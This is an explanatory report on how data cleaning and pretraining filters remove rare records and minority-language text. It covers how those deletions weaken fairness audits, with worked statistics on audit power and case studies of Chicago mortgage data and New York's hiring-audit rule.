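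*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers a theory of why single examples matter, which treats each class in a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, and a model may not be able to classify a rare one until it has seen an example of it.

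If there is only one example, the model has to memorize its label. This is different from copying long passages of text. Feldman defines it as

**memorization = P(right label after training with the example) − P(right label after training without it)**

Whether memorizing the label is useful depends on how rare the subpopulation is. In a dataset of n examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all cases will probably turn up again, so the memorized label will help. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the label will hardly ever be useful. But no one can tell from a single example which kind of subpopulation it came from, so a model can get close to the lowest possible error only by memorizing the labels from both kinds.

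Feldman illustrates the loss of accuracy with 50,000 kinds of item, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the lowest achievable error rate is about 15%, and a model that fails to fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. Deleting them before training would raise the error rate by at least as much, because a model cannot memorize examples that are missing from its training data.

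The theory also explains why rare examples are hard to clean. In a common subpopulation, similar examples reveal that a label is wrong, but a one-off example has none. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare subpopulations are statistically indistinguishable during training. Detectors that mistake hard images for label errors face the same difficulty.

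Experiments on images and language support the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends it by suggesting that memorized rare examples also help models handle new combinations of rare features. But the theory is about predicting labels, and a language model that writes text may behave differently. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorization can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far some of the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

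### Queer slang and quality scores

Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, compared a filter's scores for minority language with how well a model handles it. They collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, all of which their annotators judged harmless. They scored the sentences with the quality and toxicity filters of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and then tested a model with a billion parameters that had trained on Dolma. Their measure was

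**bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes**

Fewer bits per byte is better. A model that gives the four-byte word "slay" a probability of 1/16 scores 1 bit per byte, and a model that gives it 1/256 scores 2.

Slang terms with lower quality scores had higher bits per byte, so the model handled them worse. One sentence in the paper links filtering to "lower" bits per byte, but this must be a slip, because the paper reports a negative correlation between quality and bits per byte and explains that filtering made the model worse at this slang. Toxicity scores had no significant correlation with bits per byte, so Veloso and colleagues suspect the quality filter more than the toxicity filter, but they say only that it "might be" responsible.

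This correlation has another plausible explanation. Short, informal sentences may get low quality scores and also be hard for any model to predict, in which case the slang would have been hard for the model even without Dolma's quality filter. To test this, researchers would need to train a second model on the same corpus without the filter.

Veloso and colleagues showed that a small amount of text can make a difference. They further trained another billion-parameter model on roughly 2,700 sentences, 80% of their dataset. On the remaining sentences, its bits per byte fell from 1.61 to 1.34, and its score on a test of anti-queer bias also improved. Some of the gain in bits per byte may simply come from training on short, informal sentences.

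More text about a group is not necessarily better, though. Among models trained on 25 corpora, those that handled queer slang better tended to show more anti-queer bias, although the correlation was not statistically significant. Veloso and colleagues suggest that much of the text about queer people in those corpora is hostile or written by outsiders.

### Good text that resembles the ordinary web

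Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined quality classifiers like GPT-3's. Given a small "high-quality" collection to imitate, an ideal classifier of this kind ranks web documents by

**how common such documents are in the collection / how common they are on the web**

A document therefore needs to resemble the collection and differ from the rest of the web. Suppose chatty advice makes up 10% of the collection and 10% of the web, while encyclopaedic prose makes up 2% of the collection and 1% of the web. The ratio of the collection share to the web share is 1 for the advice and 2 for the prose, so the classifier ranks the prose higher, although advice is five times as common in the collection.

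Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text that they filtered more and more strictly. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most of the high-quality collections they tried, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the collection itself. With two of the collections, the models became worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text.

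One study divided a collection of documents into tenths by classifier score. As the filter on the training data became stricter, the models kept improving on the top tenth but became much worse on the bottom tenth, which contained the documents most like ordinary web text.

The study describes this selection as useful because the top tenth is more relevant to the benchmarks and text that resembles the web is more likely to be noisy. That is reasonable if the goal is to answer exam questions, but benchmark scores can rise while a model gets worse at text its developers chose as an example of quality. The study does not identify whose writing or which subjects ended up in the bottom tenth.

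### When unfiltered text wins

Those experiments always had enough filtered text to train on without repetition. A developer with plenty of computing power but limited text faces a different choice. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this case in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, often repeating the same sample many times. The samples contained between 670 million and 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

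| Filter | Share of text kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Limit on repetition | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

With little computation, the unfiltered text produced the worst models, but it produced the best ones when they had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with these documents than without them, except when the added text was eight times the size of the original sample. In that case, the model was still improving when training stopped.

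A simplified mathematical model in the paper helps explain why size matters. Suppose a model must learn several unrelated tasks but has room for only some of them. Each task contributes to the average error in proportion to how often it occurs, so, all else being equal, a small model that minimizes this error will fail at the rarest tasks first. The paper does not apply this to rare groups or emergencies, but it suggests that removing junk could help a small model with rare cases, as long as the filter keeps those cases.

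Larger samples needed more training before unfiltered text outperformed the RefinedWeb version. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. Extrapolating to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations. The exact figure is very uncertain because the collection is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample. But it is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs, so developers with less computing power still have good reason to filter.

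The results also provide little evidence about rare inputs. Mohri and colleagues tested how well the models predicted text from C4, the educational pages in FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic texts in Cosmopedia, all of which are mainly mainstream English. A large model trained on unfiltered text may have an even bigger advantage on text in dialects or about unusual emergencies, because its training data include the documents that filters remove, but the study did not measure this.

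Mohri and colleagues also derive a condition for filtering to help. Among the training documents most similar to a question, the filter must keep a larger share of those with the right answer than of those with a wrong one. Suppose ten documents discuss a rare poisoning. Eight give the right treatment in plain language, and two repeat a myth in polished prose. If a quality filter keeps only one document with the right treatment and one with the myth, the share with the right answer falls from 80% to 50%.

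In a brief check on four exam subjects, including medical genetics, web documents supporting the right answer were at least 12 times as common as documents contradicting it. An AI model judged whether each document supported or contradicted the answer. The balance could be worse for subjects that attract more misinformation.

### Removing toxic text

Developers remove toxic text so that models will not produce it, but a model that has seen little abuse may be bad at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. They concluded that developers may have to choose between a model that produces less toxic text and one that is better at identifying it. The second would be more useful to a website protecting its users from abuse.

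Some toxic training data may even make a model easier to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on clean text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a message board known for abusive posts. Without any correction, the models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. The researchers then tried correcting the models with instructions in the prompt and with steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. The results below are for a model whose training data were 10% toxic.

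| Correction | First toxicity test | Second toxicity test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Prompting | 29.1 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 |

Li, Chen and colleagues report that this model responded better to both corrections than a model trained on clean text. With weak steering, it was less toxic than any alternative they tested.

These results come from small models, but they weaken the case for very strict toxicity filters, which also remove harmless text about some marginalized groups. A looser filter followed by correction might keep more of that text, but Li, Chen and colleagues did not test whether it would make models better for those groups. Developers still have reason to filter toxic text, because the correction helps only if someone applies it, and anyone who can download the model can leave it out.

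### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering seems to work better against specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and its partners trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with and without text related to biological weapons. They tested the models with questions on related but less dangerous biology. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.

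In one question format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. This resistance matters for models that anyone can download and modify. However, the models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, which limits filtering as a safeguard.

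EleutherAI found no loss of unrelated abilities, but its tests could have missed some side effects. It tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped with the knowledge it wanted to remove. A patient with a viral infection or an inherited disease might need that knowledge. The blocklist was also broad. When the team used a classifier to review the documents it flagged in the final training phase, nearly half passed. EleutherAI acknowledges that removing so much text could have unpredictable effects that standard benchmarks do not capture.

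The team suspects that filtering works better on knowledge than on toxicity because precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on such facts. If so, a filter can also easily remove harmless rare facts by accident.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured more directly what a model loses. They removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In some versions they removed whole documents, and in others only the medical tokens, so that a page about hydroponic farming that briefly mentions *E. coli* could stay in the corpus without that passage.

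| Largest model | Token filtering | Document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Training an unfiltered model would need to be equally bad at medical text | 1/7,000 of the computation | About 1/30 of the computation |
| Two medical exams | Around chance | Around chance |
| Biology | Slightly worse | No noticeable loss |
| Other subjects | No noticeable loss | No noticeable loss |

For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The table shows a larger biology loss for token filtering because it also removed far more medical ability.

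When Rathi and Radford asked the token-filtered models common health questions, the answers were at most a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's. Some were obvious nonsense, but others were fluent and false, such as one that described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. A user might not realise from such an answer that the model had learned almost nothing about medicine.

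A developer can reduce this danger by training the model to refuse such questions. After this training, a model trained without the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused hardly any ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. All the filtered models also had trouble distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so a developer could not easily let them discuss one but not the other.

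In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Larger models could tolerate junk in Mohri and colleagues' experiments, but they did not make up for missing text in these. A small amount of surviving text did help. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to the filter's decisions, even a slight increase in errors made the filter much less effective at removing medical ability. A quality filter that accidentally removes most of the text on a subject may therefore do far less damage than one that removes all of it. But medicine is a common subject, so a small fraction of the text on it is still many documents, unlike a small fraction of the text on a rare emergency.

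## How deleted records weaken later audits

Developers, regulators and journalists use audits to check whether a system treats groups equally or fails in dangerous cases. An audit is a statistical study, so deleted records can make its results unreliable. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audit methods for medical risk models, points out that a result showing no disparity has at least three possible explanations. There may be no disparity, the auditor may have tested the wrong features, or the group may be too small for the test to detect anything. The reported result looks the same in each case. Deletion makes groups smaller and adds a fourth possibility, that the disparity was in the deleted records.

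### How deletion reduces power

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model makes wrong predictions about one group more often than a known reference rate of 5%. The group has 1,000 records, and the model is wrong about 80 of them, or 8%. In repeated samples of this size, the observed rate would typically miss the true rate by about one standard error:

**standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]**

Here p is the group's error rate and n is its number of records, so the standard error is 0.86 percentage points. Statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists, is then approximately

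**power = Φ(gap / standard error − 1.96)**

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x, and 1.96 is the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The gap of 3 points is about 3.5 standard errors, which gives a power of 94%.

Now suppose that cleaning deletes 400 of the 1,000 records. The effect depends on which ones.

| Records left for the audit | Error rate among them | Standard error | Power |
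|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 8% | 0.86 points | 94% |
| 600, after random deletion | 8% | 1.11 points | 77% |
| 600, after losing 44 of the 80 wrong predictions | 6% | 0.97 points | 18% |

Random deletion makes the audit less precise, but the audit would probably still find the disparity. Selective deletion is much worse because it also shrinks the apparent gap from 3 points to 1. In the last row, this happens when cleaning deletes the records of 55% of the people the model gets wrong and 39% of those it gets right. That difference isn't extreme, and it could easily arise if the model is worse at predicting outcomes for people with incomplete or unusual records.

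Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for how many records an auditor needs. For a known reference rate and a power of 80%, their general formula reduces to

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / gap²**

An auditor would need about 640 records to detect a rate of 8% against a reference of 5%, but about 4,400 to detect a rate of 6%.

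These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, auditors often have to estimate the reference rate from another group, which adds a second source of error. If that group also has 1,000 records, the power with no deletion is 78% instead of 94%. Second, some measures use only some of the records. The equal opportunity gap, for example, depends only on people whose true outcome is positive. If 100 of the 1,000 people have a disease, and the model misses 8% of those cases compared with a reference rate of 5%, power is only about 20%. In Singh and colleagues' income-prediction example, an audit of this gap needs about 1.6 times as many records as one that compares how often each group receives a positive prediction.

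### The range of possible error rates

An auditor who has only the 600 remaining records cannot tell which row of the table applies. But an auditor who also knows how many records cleaning removed can calculate limits on the error rate for the original 1,000. In the last row, the model is wrong for 36 of the remaining people. The error rate for the whole group is therefore between 3.6% (36 / 1,000), if the model was right for all 400 deleted people, and 43.6% (436 / 1,000), if it was wrong for all of them.

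The distance between these bounds always equals the deletion rate, so here it is 40 percentage points. With a deletion rate of 1%, it would be one point. Unlike a confidence interval, the bounds won't narrow as more records are collected if cleaning still deletes 40% of them.

Even bounds as wide as 3.6% to 43.6% can show what someone would have to believe to dismiss a disparity. The group's true error rate is above 5% if the model was wrong about more than 14 of the 400 deleted people, or 3.5%. The model was wrong about 6% of the people who remain, so the disparity disappears only if it did considerably better on the deleted records. That would be surprising if cleaning removed those records because they were incomplete or odd.

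Deletion can also exaggerate a disparity. If the 400 deleted records had included only 8 of the 80 wrong predictions, the observed error rate would have been 12%, and the auditor would almost certainly have found a gap more than twice the real one.

### Cleaning the test data like the training data

Developers commonly clean a dataset once and then split it into training and test data. An audit that uses this test data cannot show how well the model performs for people whose records were removed. In the example, the model is wrong about 6% of people whose records pass the cleaning rules and 11% of people whose records fail them. A test set cleaned by the same rules gives an error rate of 6%, and would do so even if the model were wrong about everyone whose records fail.

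More data make this mistake more convincing because the confidence interval narrows around the same wrong estimate. With 600 records, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.1% to 7.9%. With 6,000 records cleaned in the same way, it runs from 5.4% to 6.6%. The larger audit would probably detect that the group is worse off than the reference, but it would underestimate the gap by two-thirds.

The face-recognition tests described earlier have the same weakness when developers remove every pair of people who look too similar. Singh and colleagues' general advice is that auditors who cannot sample at random from the people who will be subject to a model should limit their conclusions to the population they did sample. For a cleaned test set, that population is people whose records pass the cleaning rules.

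An audit can legitimately use the same cleaning rules if the deployed system also applies them and sends people whose records they exclude to a human. The audit then covers the people the model scores, but someone still has to check how the others fare.

### When an audit finds no failures

For rare but dangerous situations, an audit may find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is approximately

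**highest plausible rate = 3 / n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Suppose a model that sorts emergency calls fails on 2% of calls about a particular danger. The table shows what an auditor could conclude from finding no failures, and how likely the auditor is to miss the problem.

| Such calls in the test data | Highest plausible rate after no failures | Chance of seeing no failures |
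|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 30 | 10% | 55% |
| 10 | 30% | 82% |

The rule slightly overstates the limit when there are few cases. With 10 cases, the exact limit is 26%. Even so, if a cleaning step reduces 300 such calls to 30, an audit that would almost certainly have found the fault will probably miss it. The file may contain so many other calls that losing 270 hardly changes its size.

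The cases must also be independent. Three hundred records that describe ten incidents count as closer to ten cases. The limit also applies only to the kinds of call that remain after cleaning. If staff leave more fields blank during the most urgent calls, and the analyst deletes incomplete records, a perfect result on the remaining calls is weak evidence about the urgent ones.

### A mortgage audit in Chicago

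*Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026) gives an example from real administrative data. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires nearly every mortgage lender to report its applications, including the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. Rathod and colleagues cleaned the 2023 records for the Chicago area in four steps.

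| Step | Applications left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 204,100 | |
| Keep only loans made and applications denied | 134,894 | 33.9% |
| Remove records without race, sex or ethnicity | 106,754 | 20.9% |
| Remove missing or invalid incomes | 104,477 | 2.1% |
| Remove the highest and lowest 0.5% of incomes | 103,481 | 1.0% |

They then grouped applicants with similar finances into five clusters and compared approval rates within each. They used the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which an approval rate below 80% of the reference group's is a warning sign. Ten of 45 comparisons fell below this threshold, and all ten concerned race. In one cluster, lenders denied 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of White applicants.

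The second step removed 28,140 applications before Rathod and colleagues measured discrimination. They give no reason, but an obvious one is that nobody can assign an applicant of unknown race to a racial group. They were careful about deletion elsewhere. They left interest rates out of the clustering because lenders report rates only for loans they make, so requiring that field would have deleted every denied application. When they removed another 3.8% of records because of gaps in other financial fields, they checked that the denial rate had barely changed (23.5% against 23.9%). They report no such check for the much larger loss of 20.9% in the second step, although the file contained the lenders' decisions on those applications.

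Whether the loss matters depends on why race is missing. If someone applies in person and declines to state their race, the lender must try to record it from their appearance or surname, according to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. That duty does not apply to online, postal or telephone applications. The CFPB also says that some lenders report demographic information at abnormally low rates. First Union, a bank that had moved aggressively into internet lending, was an early, extreme case. Nearly 90% of its applications in 1999 lacked race data, according to *Missing Race Data in HMDA* (Dietrich, 2001), a working paper from a US bank regulator. An analyst who dropped incomplete records would have examined little more than a tenth of the bank's applications.

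Dietrich compared applications with and without race data across the country. Among conventional refinancing loans in 1999, lenders denied 34% of applications without race data and 19% of those with it. For home purchases, the rates were almost the same (28% and 29%). Counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations also had more applications without race data. Dietrich concluded that dropping applications without race data may understate the gaps in denial rates that regulators use for initial screening, but may lead the statistical models they use later to overstate the effect of race. However, the county figures are weak evidence about individual applicants, and the analysis did not account for creditworthiness.

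More recent data may point the other way. In 2021, 23% of all HMDA records lacked demographic data, according to *The Critical Need to Address Missing Data in HMDA* by NCRC, an American non-profit that studies fair lending. NCRC found that the borrowers in these records had an average income of $180,000, higher than any racial group's, and suggested that White and Asian people may be more common among them than in the other records. But the 23% includes loans that lenders bought from one another, over 80% of which lacked the data. The Chicago audit had already removed such loans in its first step.

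The direction of any bias in Chicago is therefore unknown, but the missing records leave only the size of the racial gap in denial rates uncertain, not its existence. In the cleaned data, lenders denied 38.6% of Black applicants and 20.9% of White applicants, a gap of 17.7 points. Suppose the removed applicants had the same racial mix as the rest. If there was no gap among them, the overall gap would be 14 points, and if their gap was 30 points, it would be about 20. The overall gap would disappear only if lenders had denied the removed White applicants at a rate about 67 points higher than the removed Black applicants, which is hardly believable. The gap does not by itself establish discrimination, because HMDA data do not include credit scores.

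Dropping records of unknown race remains common. According to Fortune's *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans* (2024), NCRC now drops them when it calculates each race's share of loans. Suppose 8 of 100 borrowers are Black, 72 belong to other groups and 20 did not state their race. Dropping the 20 gives a Black share of 10%, but the true share could be from 8% to 28%.

### Groups too small to test

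Rathod and colleagues also left out any racial group with fewer than 30 members in a cluster, "to avoid unreliable ratios". Comparing six racial groups with White applicants in each of five clusters would have taken 30 comparisons, and they made 25.

One of the comparisons the auditors kept shows why a minimum group size is reasonable. The audit's most extreme ratio, 0.25, comes from a cluster in which lenders approved 2 of 34 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants, compared with 23% of White applicants. The 95% confidence interval for the group's approval rate runs from under 1% to about 20%, so the ratio could be as high as 0.85, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The comparison for Black applicants with a denial rate of 44.8% is far more reliable because it covers 2,146 people.

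Another part of the audit set its minimum much too high. Software searched for combinations of characteristics that predict denial, but considered only those found in at least 10% of all applications. It found no pattern involving race. But denied Black applicants made up only about 6% of the file, so no pattern about them could have qualified, however strong. Rathod and colleagues recognise this and do not treat the result as evidence of fairness.

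In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how large a group must be for a test to show that it is at a disadvantage. Suppose a model rejects 90% of all applicants. It would reject every member of a group of 20 by chance 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so that result doesn't establish discrimination. Ferrara and colleagues find that such a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before a test can show a disadvantage. They call the range below this the "no-power" zone. Cleaning can push a group into this zone. If it removes 40% of a group of 50, the remaining 30 are too few for the test to show a disadvantage, even if the model rejects them all.

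The minimum group size is lower when the model rejects a smaller share of applicants. If it rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 is large enough, provided the model rejects at least 9 of those 10.

Ferrara and colleagues propose a test that adapts to each group's size, instead of a fixed threshold that is the same for 10 people as for 10,000. They also discuss an earlier approach that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. This avoids false alarms about tiny groups but can miss severe harm to them. A 40-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of the population scores 0.4 points, while a 1-point gap for half the population scores 0.5.

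### New York's 2% rule

New York City law sets a minimum group size for bias audits of hiring software. Employers there may use software that plays a major part in hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people in each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and in each combination of these. The auditor then divides each category's selection rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio.

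Under the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. But the published summary must include the number of applicants in that category, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for the omission. Anyone can therefore calculate the missing ratio. This is much better than the practice Simson and colleagues found in research on the COMPAS data, where most papers discarded the small groups.

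The city added the exclusion after public comments on an earlier draft. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives no reason for it. The most likely reason is reliability, since at least two of the comments listed on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* raised concerns about sample sizes. Privacy is a poor explanation, because the summary must reveal the excluded category's size and selection rate. If a category has one applicant and a selection rate of 0%, any reader can tell that the software rejected that person.

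In an example in the rule, only one of the 14 combinations of sex, race and ethnicity has an impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. That ratio is 0.789, for Native American women. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%, which is few enough that an auditor could leave out their ratio. But the ratio is weak evidence of bias because it depends so heavily on one person. The software selected 7 of the 17 women, and if it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

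A percentage is also a crude way to identify unreliable figures. NYU Langone Health said in its comments on the draft that it had received 368,536 applications in a year. In an audit of that size, the rule would let an auditor leave out a category of 7,000 people, although the margin of error for its selection rate would be at most 1.2 points. But one of the rule's examples has only 168 applicants, and the auditor must calculate a ratio for the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4% of the data. A minimum based on the number of people would avoid both results.

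People with no recorded sex or race may be a bigger omission. In the first example, the software also assessed 250 of them, more than three times as many as in all the combined categories below 2%. The auditor leaves them out of every ratio and only has to publish how many there were.

Federal hiring guidelines contain a similar threshold. The 2000 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* directs larger employers to check each year for adverse effects on every group that makes up at least 2% of the relevant workforce. If an employer has made too few selections to judge, it must keep collecting data until it has enough. Pooling several years of data fixes the problem of small numbers, though a biased process could stay in use in the meantime.

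How well the New York rule works also depends on the city's enforcement, which the state comptroller called "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Small numbers in public statistics

Statistical agencies often withhold small counts from published tables, partly because such counts can identify people. But hiding one number may not be enough. Suppose an agency hides a count of three deaths among a county's Native American residents. If the table also shows 120 deaths in total and 117 among everyone else, a reader can recover the hidden count by subtraction. The agency then has to hide a second number, even if it is large.

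The other reason is that small counts are unreliable. A county that records four deaths in a year could have a long-run average anywhere from about one to about ten, so differences in rank between counties with such small counts would mostly be due to chance.

Suppression normally changes only the published table, so an auditor with access to the protected file can still use every record. But people who rely on the public tables can be badly misled. Suppose an agency hides every count below 10, and a minority group has four deaths in each of 50 counties. All 50 counts are hidden, and an analyst who drops the blanks or treats them as zeros misses all 200 deaths. The agency could prevent this by publishing the state total, which is large enough to be fairly reliable and would seldom identify anyone.

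## Ways to clean data while keeping rare records

Some remedies, such as match weights that vary by group or FairDeDup's way of choosing among duplicates, apply to only one cleaning operation. Others work for any operation, but nearly all of these require the team to keep the records it removes so that someone can count, check and restore them.

### A working procedure

A team that wants to clean a file without losing its rare records can follow five steps:

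1. Save an unaltered copy of the raw file. NASA could map the ozone hole from its old satellite readings only because it had kept them.
2. Flag suspicious records in a new column before deleting anything. Two analysts can then treat the same flag differently.
3. Record a reason for each removal.
4. Report deletion rates by group and by situation.
5. Test the model on the removed records.

A useful log entry includes the rule that flagged the record and what the checker looked at and found. "Outlier" is not a good enough reason for a removal, because it only names the rule. For example, "weight six standard deviations below the norm; clinic form gives a different birth date; age corrected" describes an error and how it was found. An analyst who later reads "no form available; value kept" will know that the value might still be wrong.

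Reporting deletion rates by group and situation together, in a single table, works best. Such a table could show, for example, that cleaning a hypothetical file of 10,000 emergency calls deletes 40% of the minority group's urgent calls and 2% of all other calls.

| Calls deleted | Routine | Urgent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 171 of 8,550 (2%) | 9 of 450 (2%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) |
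| Minority group | 19 of 950 (2%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) |
| All | 190 of 9,500 (2%) | 29 of 500 (5.8%) | 219 of 10,000 (2.2%) |

A report that gave only the totals for each group and each situation would contain no figure above 5.8%.

Testing the model on removed records is harder because some of them really are wrong. If a record's label is wrong, a correct prediction would be counted as an error. Someone therefore has to check a sample and test the model on the records that turn out to be correct. The detector at the start of this report flagged 2,590 records, of which 900 were wrong. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 430 hours, but checking a random 100 would take about 17. That sample would probably show that about 35% of the flags were right, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 45%, which is precise enough to show that deleting every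 flagged record would remove many valid ones. The sample would contain only about 29 atypical valid records, though, so a team worried about a particular group or situation should sample more heavily from that group or situation.

A developer who filters billions of web pages can keep a random sample of what each filter rejects. If a filter rejects a billion pages, keeping one in 10,000 gives a sample of 100,000, which is plenty for estimating how much of a common dialect the filter removes. But if one rejected page in 100,000 describes a particular emergency, the sample will contain about one such page, and the developer would have to search all the rejected pages to find the others.

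### Recorded reasons in practice

*Know Your Context Bank* (Li, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of recorded reasons. Its protocol cleans collections of questions about databases, each paired with a query in SQL, a standard language for searching databases. Companies use these collections to show an AI model how their analysts write queries.

The protocol has two tracks. The first checks each entry on its own, with two AI models as judges. They read the question, the query and the result of running it, and the protocol removes the entry only if both agree that the query doesn't do what the question asks. The second track compares entries that seem to contradict each other. It removes one only if that entry is wrong for its own question or the other entry is better under one of ten written rules. If a judge doesn't return a usable answer, the protocol keeps both entries.

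In a set of 1,534 entries, at least one judge called each of 331 entries faulty, but the first track removed only 97. In the second track, the decision was to keep both entries in about three quarters of the 2,127 suspicious pairs. Together, the two tracks removed 157 entries (10.2%), and a log records the track, the rule and the judges' reasons for each removal.

An independent expert audit suggests that most removals were justified. The experts had checked part of a larger set, including 343 entries that the protocol removed. They had corrected the queries in 317 of those (92%), compared with 46% of all the entries they audited. But the protocol caught only 33% to 38% of the queries that the experts corrected, so its caution left many errors in place.

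Li and colleagues also tried deleting every entry that their software scored as conflicting strongly with one other entry or weakly with at least two. This removed 152 of the 1,534 entries, but 94% of those supposedly contradicted an entry that answered a different question. It also missed 117 of the 157 entries that the full protocol removed. A model trained on data cleaned this way did no better than a control, while the full protocol improved accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points over a random selection of the same size. These comparisons used only one training run per dataset.

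The protocol cleaned database questions and may not work well on records of people. A judge can run a query and look at the result, but there is no similar test of whether a patient's recorded age is right. Two AI judges may also agree because they make the same mistake. While calibrating the judges, a human expert found errors that both had made. Both might mistake an unusual but valid record of a person for an error.

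The protocol also deliberately removes some valid entries. Li and colleagues note that an entry that conflicts with many others is usually either wrong or an example of a minority convention, and their rules can remove either kind. This is sensible for a company that wants all its analysts to count customers the same way, but a similar rule for the order of people's names would delete or alter valid records from minority groups.

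### Reweighting the records that remain

If cleaning has removed some kinds of record more often than others, an analyst can give more weight to the survivors of those kinds:

**weight = 1 / chance of being kept**

Suppose an auditor wants to measure a model's error rate for a group of 1,000 people. Cleaning keeps all 600 of the group's tidy records but only 100 of its 400 messy ones.

| | Before cleaning | Kept | Wrong predictions among those kept | Weight |
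|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy records | 600 | 600 | 36 | 1 |
| Messy records | 400 | 100 | 11 | 4 |

Without weights, the error rate is 47 / 700, or 6.7%. With weights, it is

**(36 × 1 + 11 × 4) / (600 × 1 + 100 × 4) = 80 / 1,000 = 8%**

which is the true rate if the model is wrong about 11% of all the messy records.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a quarter of the messy records now have to represent all of them. The effective sample size is approximately

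**(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / (600 × 1² + 100 × 4²) = 455**

so the weighted result is about as precise as one from 455 unweighted records, although the file contains 700. Weighting is still worthwhile here. If the auditor is testing whether the group's error rate is above a reference rate of 5%, power is about 65% with the weights and 44% without them, because the unweighted estimate hides much of the gap.

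The method assumes that the surviving messy records resemble the deleted ones. If the model is wrong about 15% of the 300 people whose records were deleted, instead of 11%, the true error rate is 9.2%, but the weighted estimate is still 8%.

Weighting is also unreliable when records have a very small chance of being kept. If only four of the 400 messy records survive, each has a weight of 100, and the effective sample size falls to about 25. If none survive, there is nothing to weight, and the auditor can only calculate bounds from the number of deleted records.

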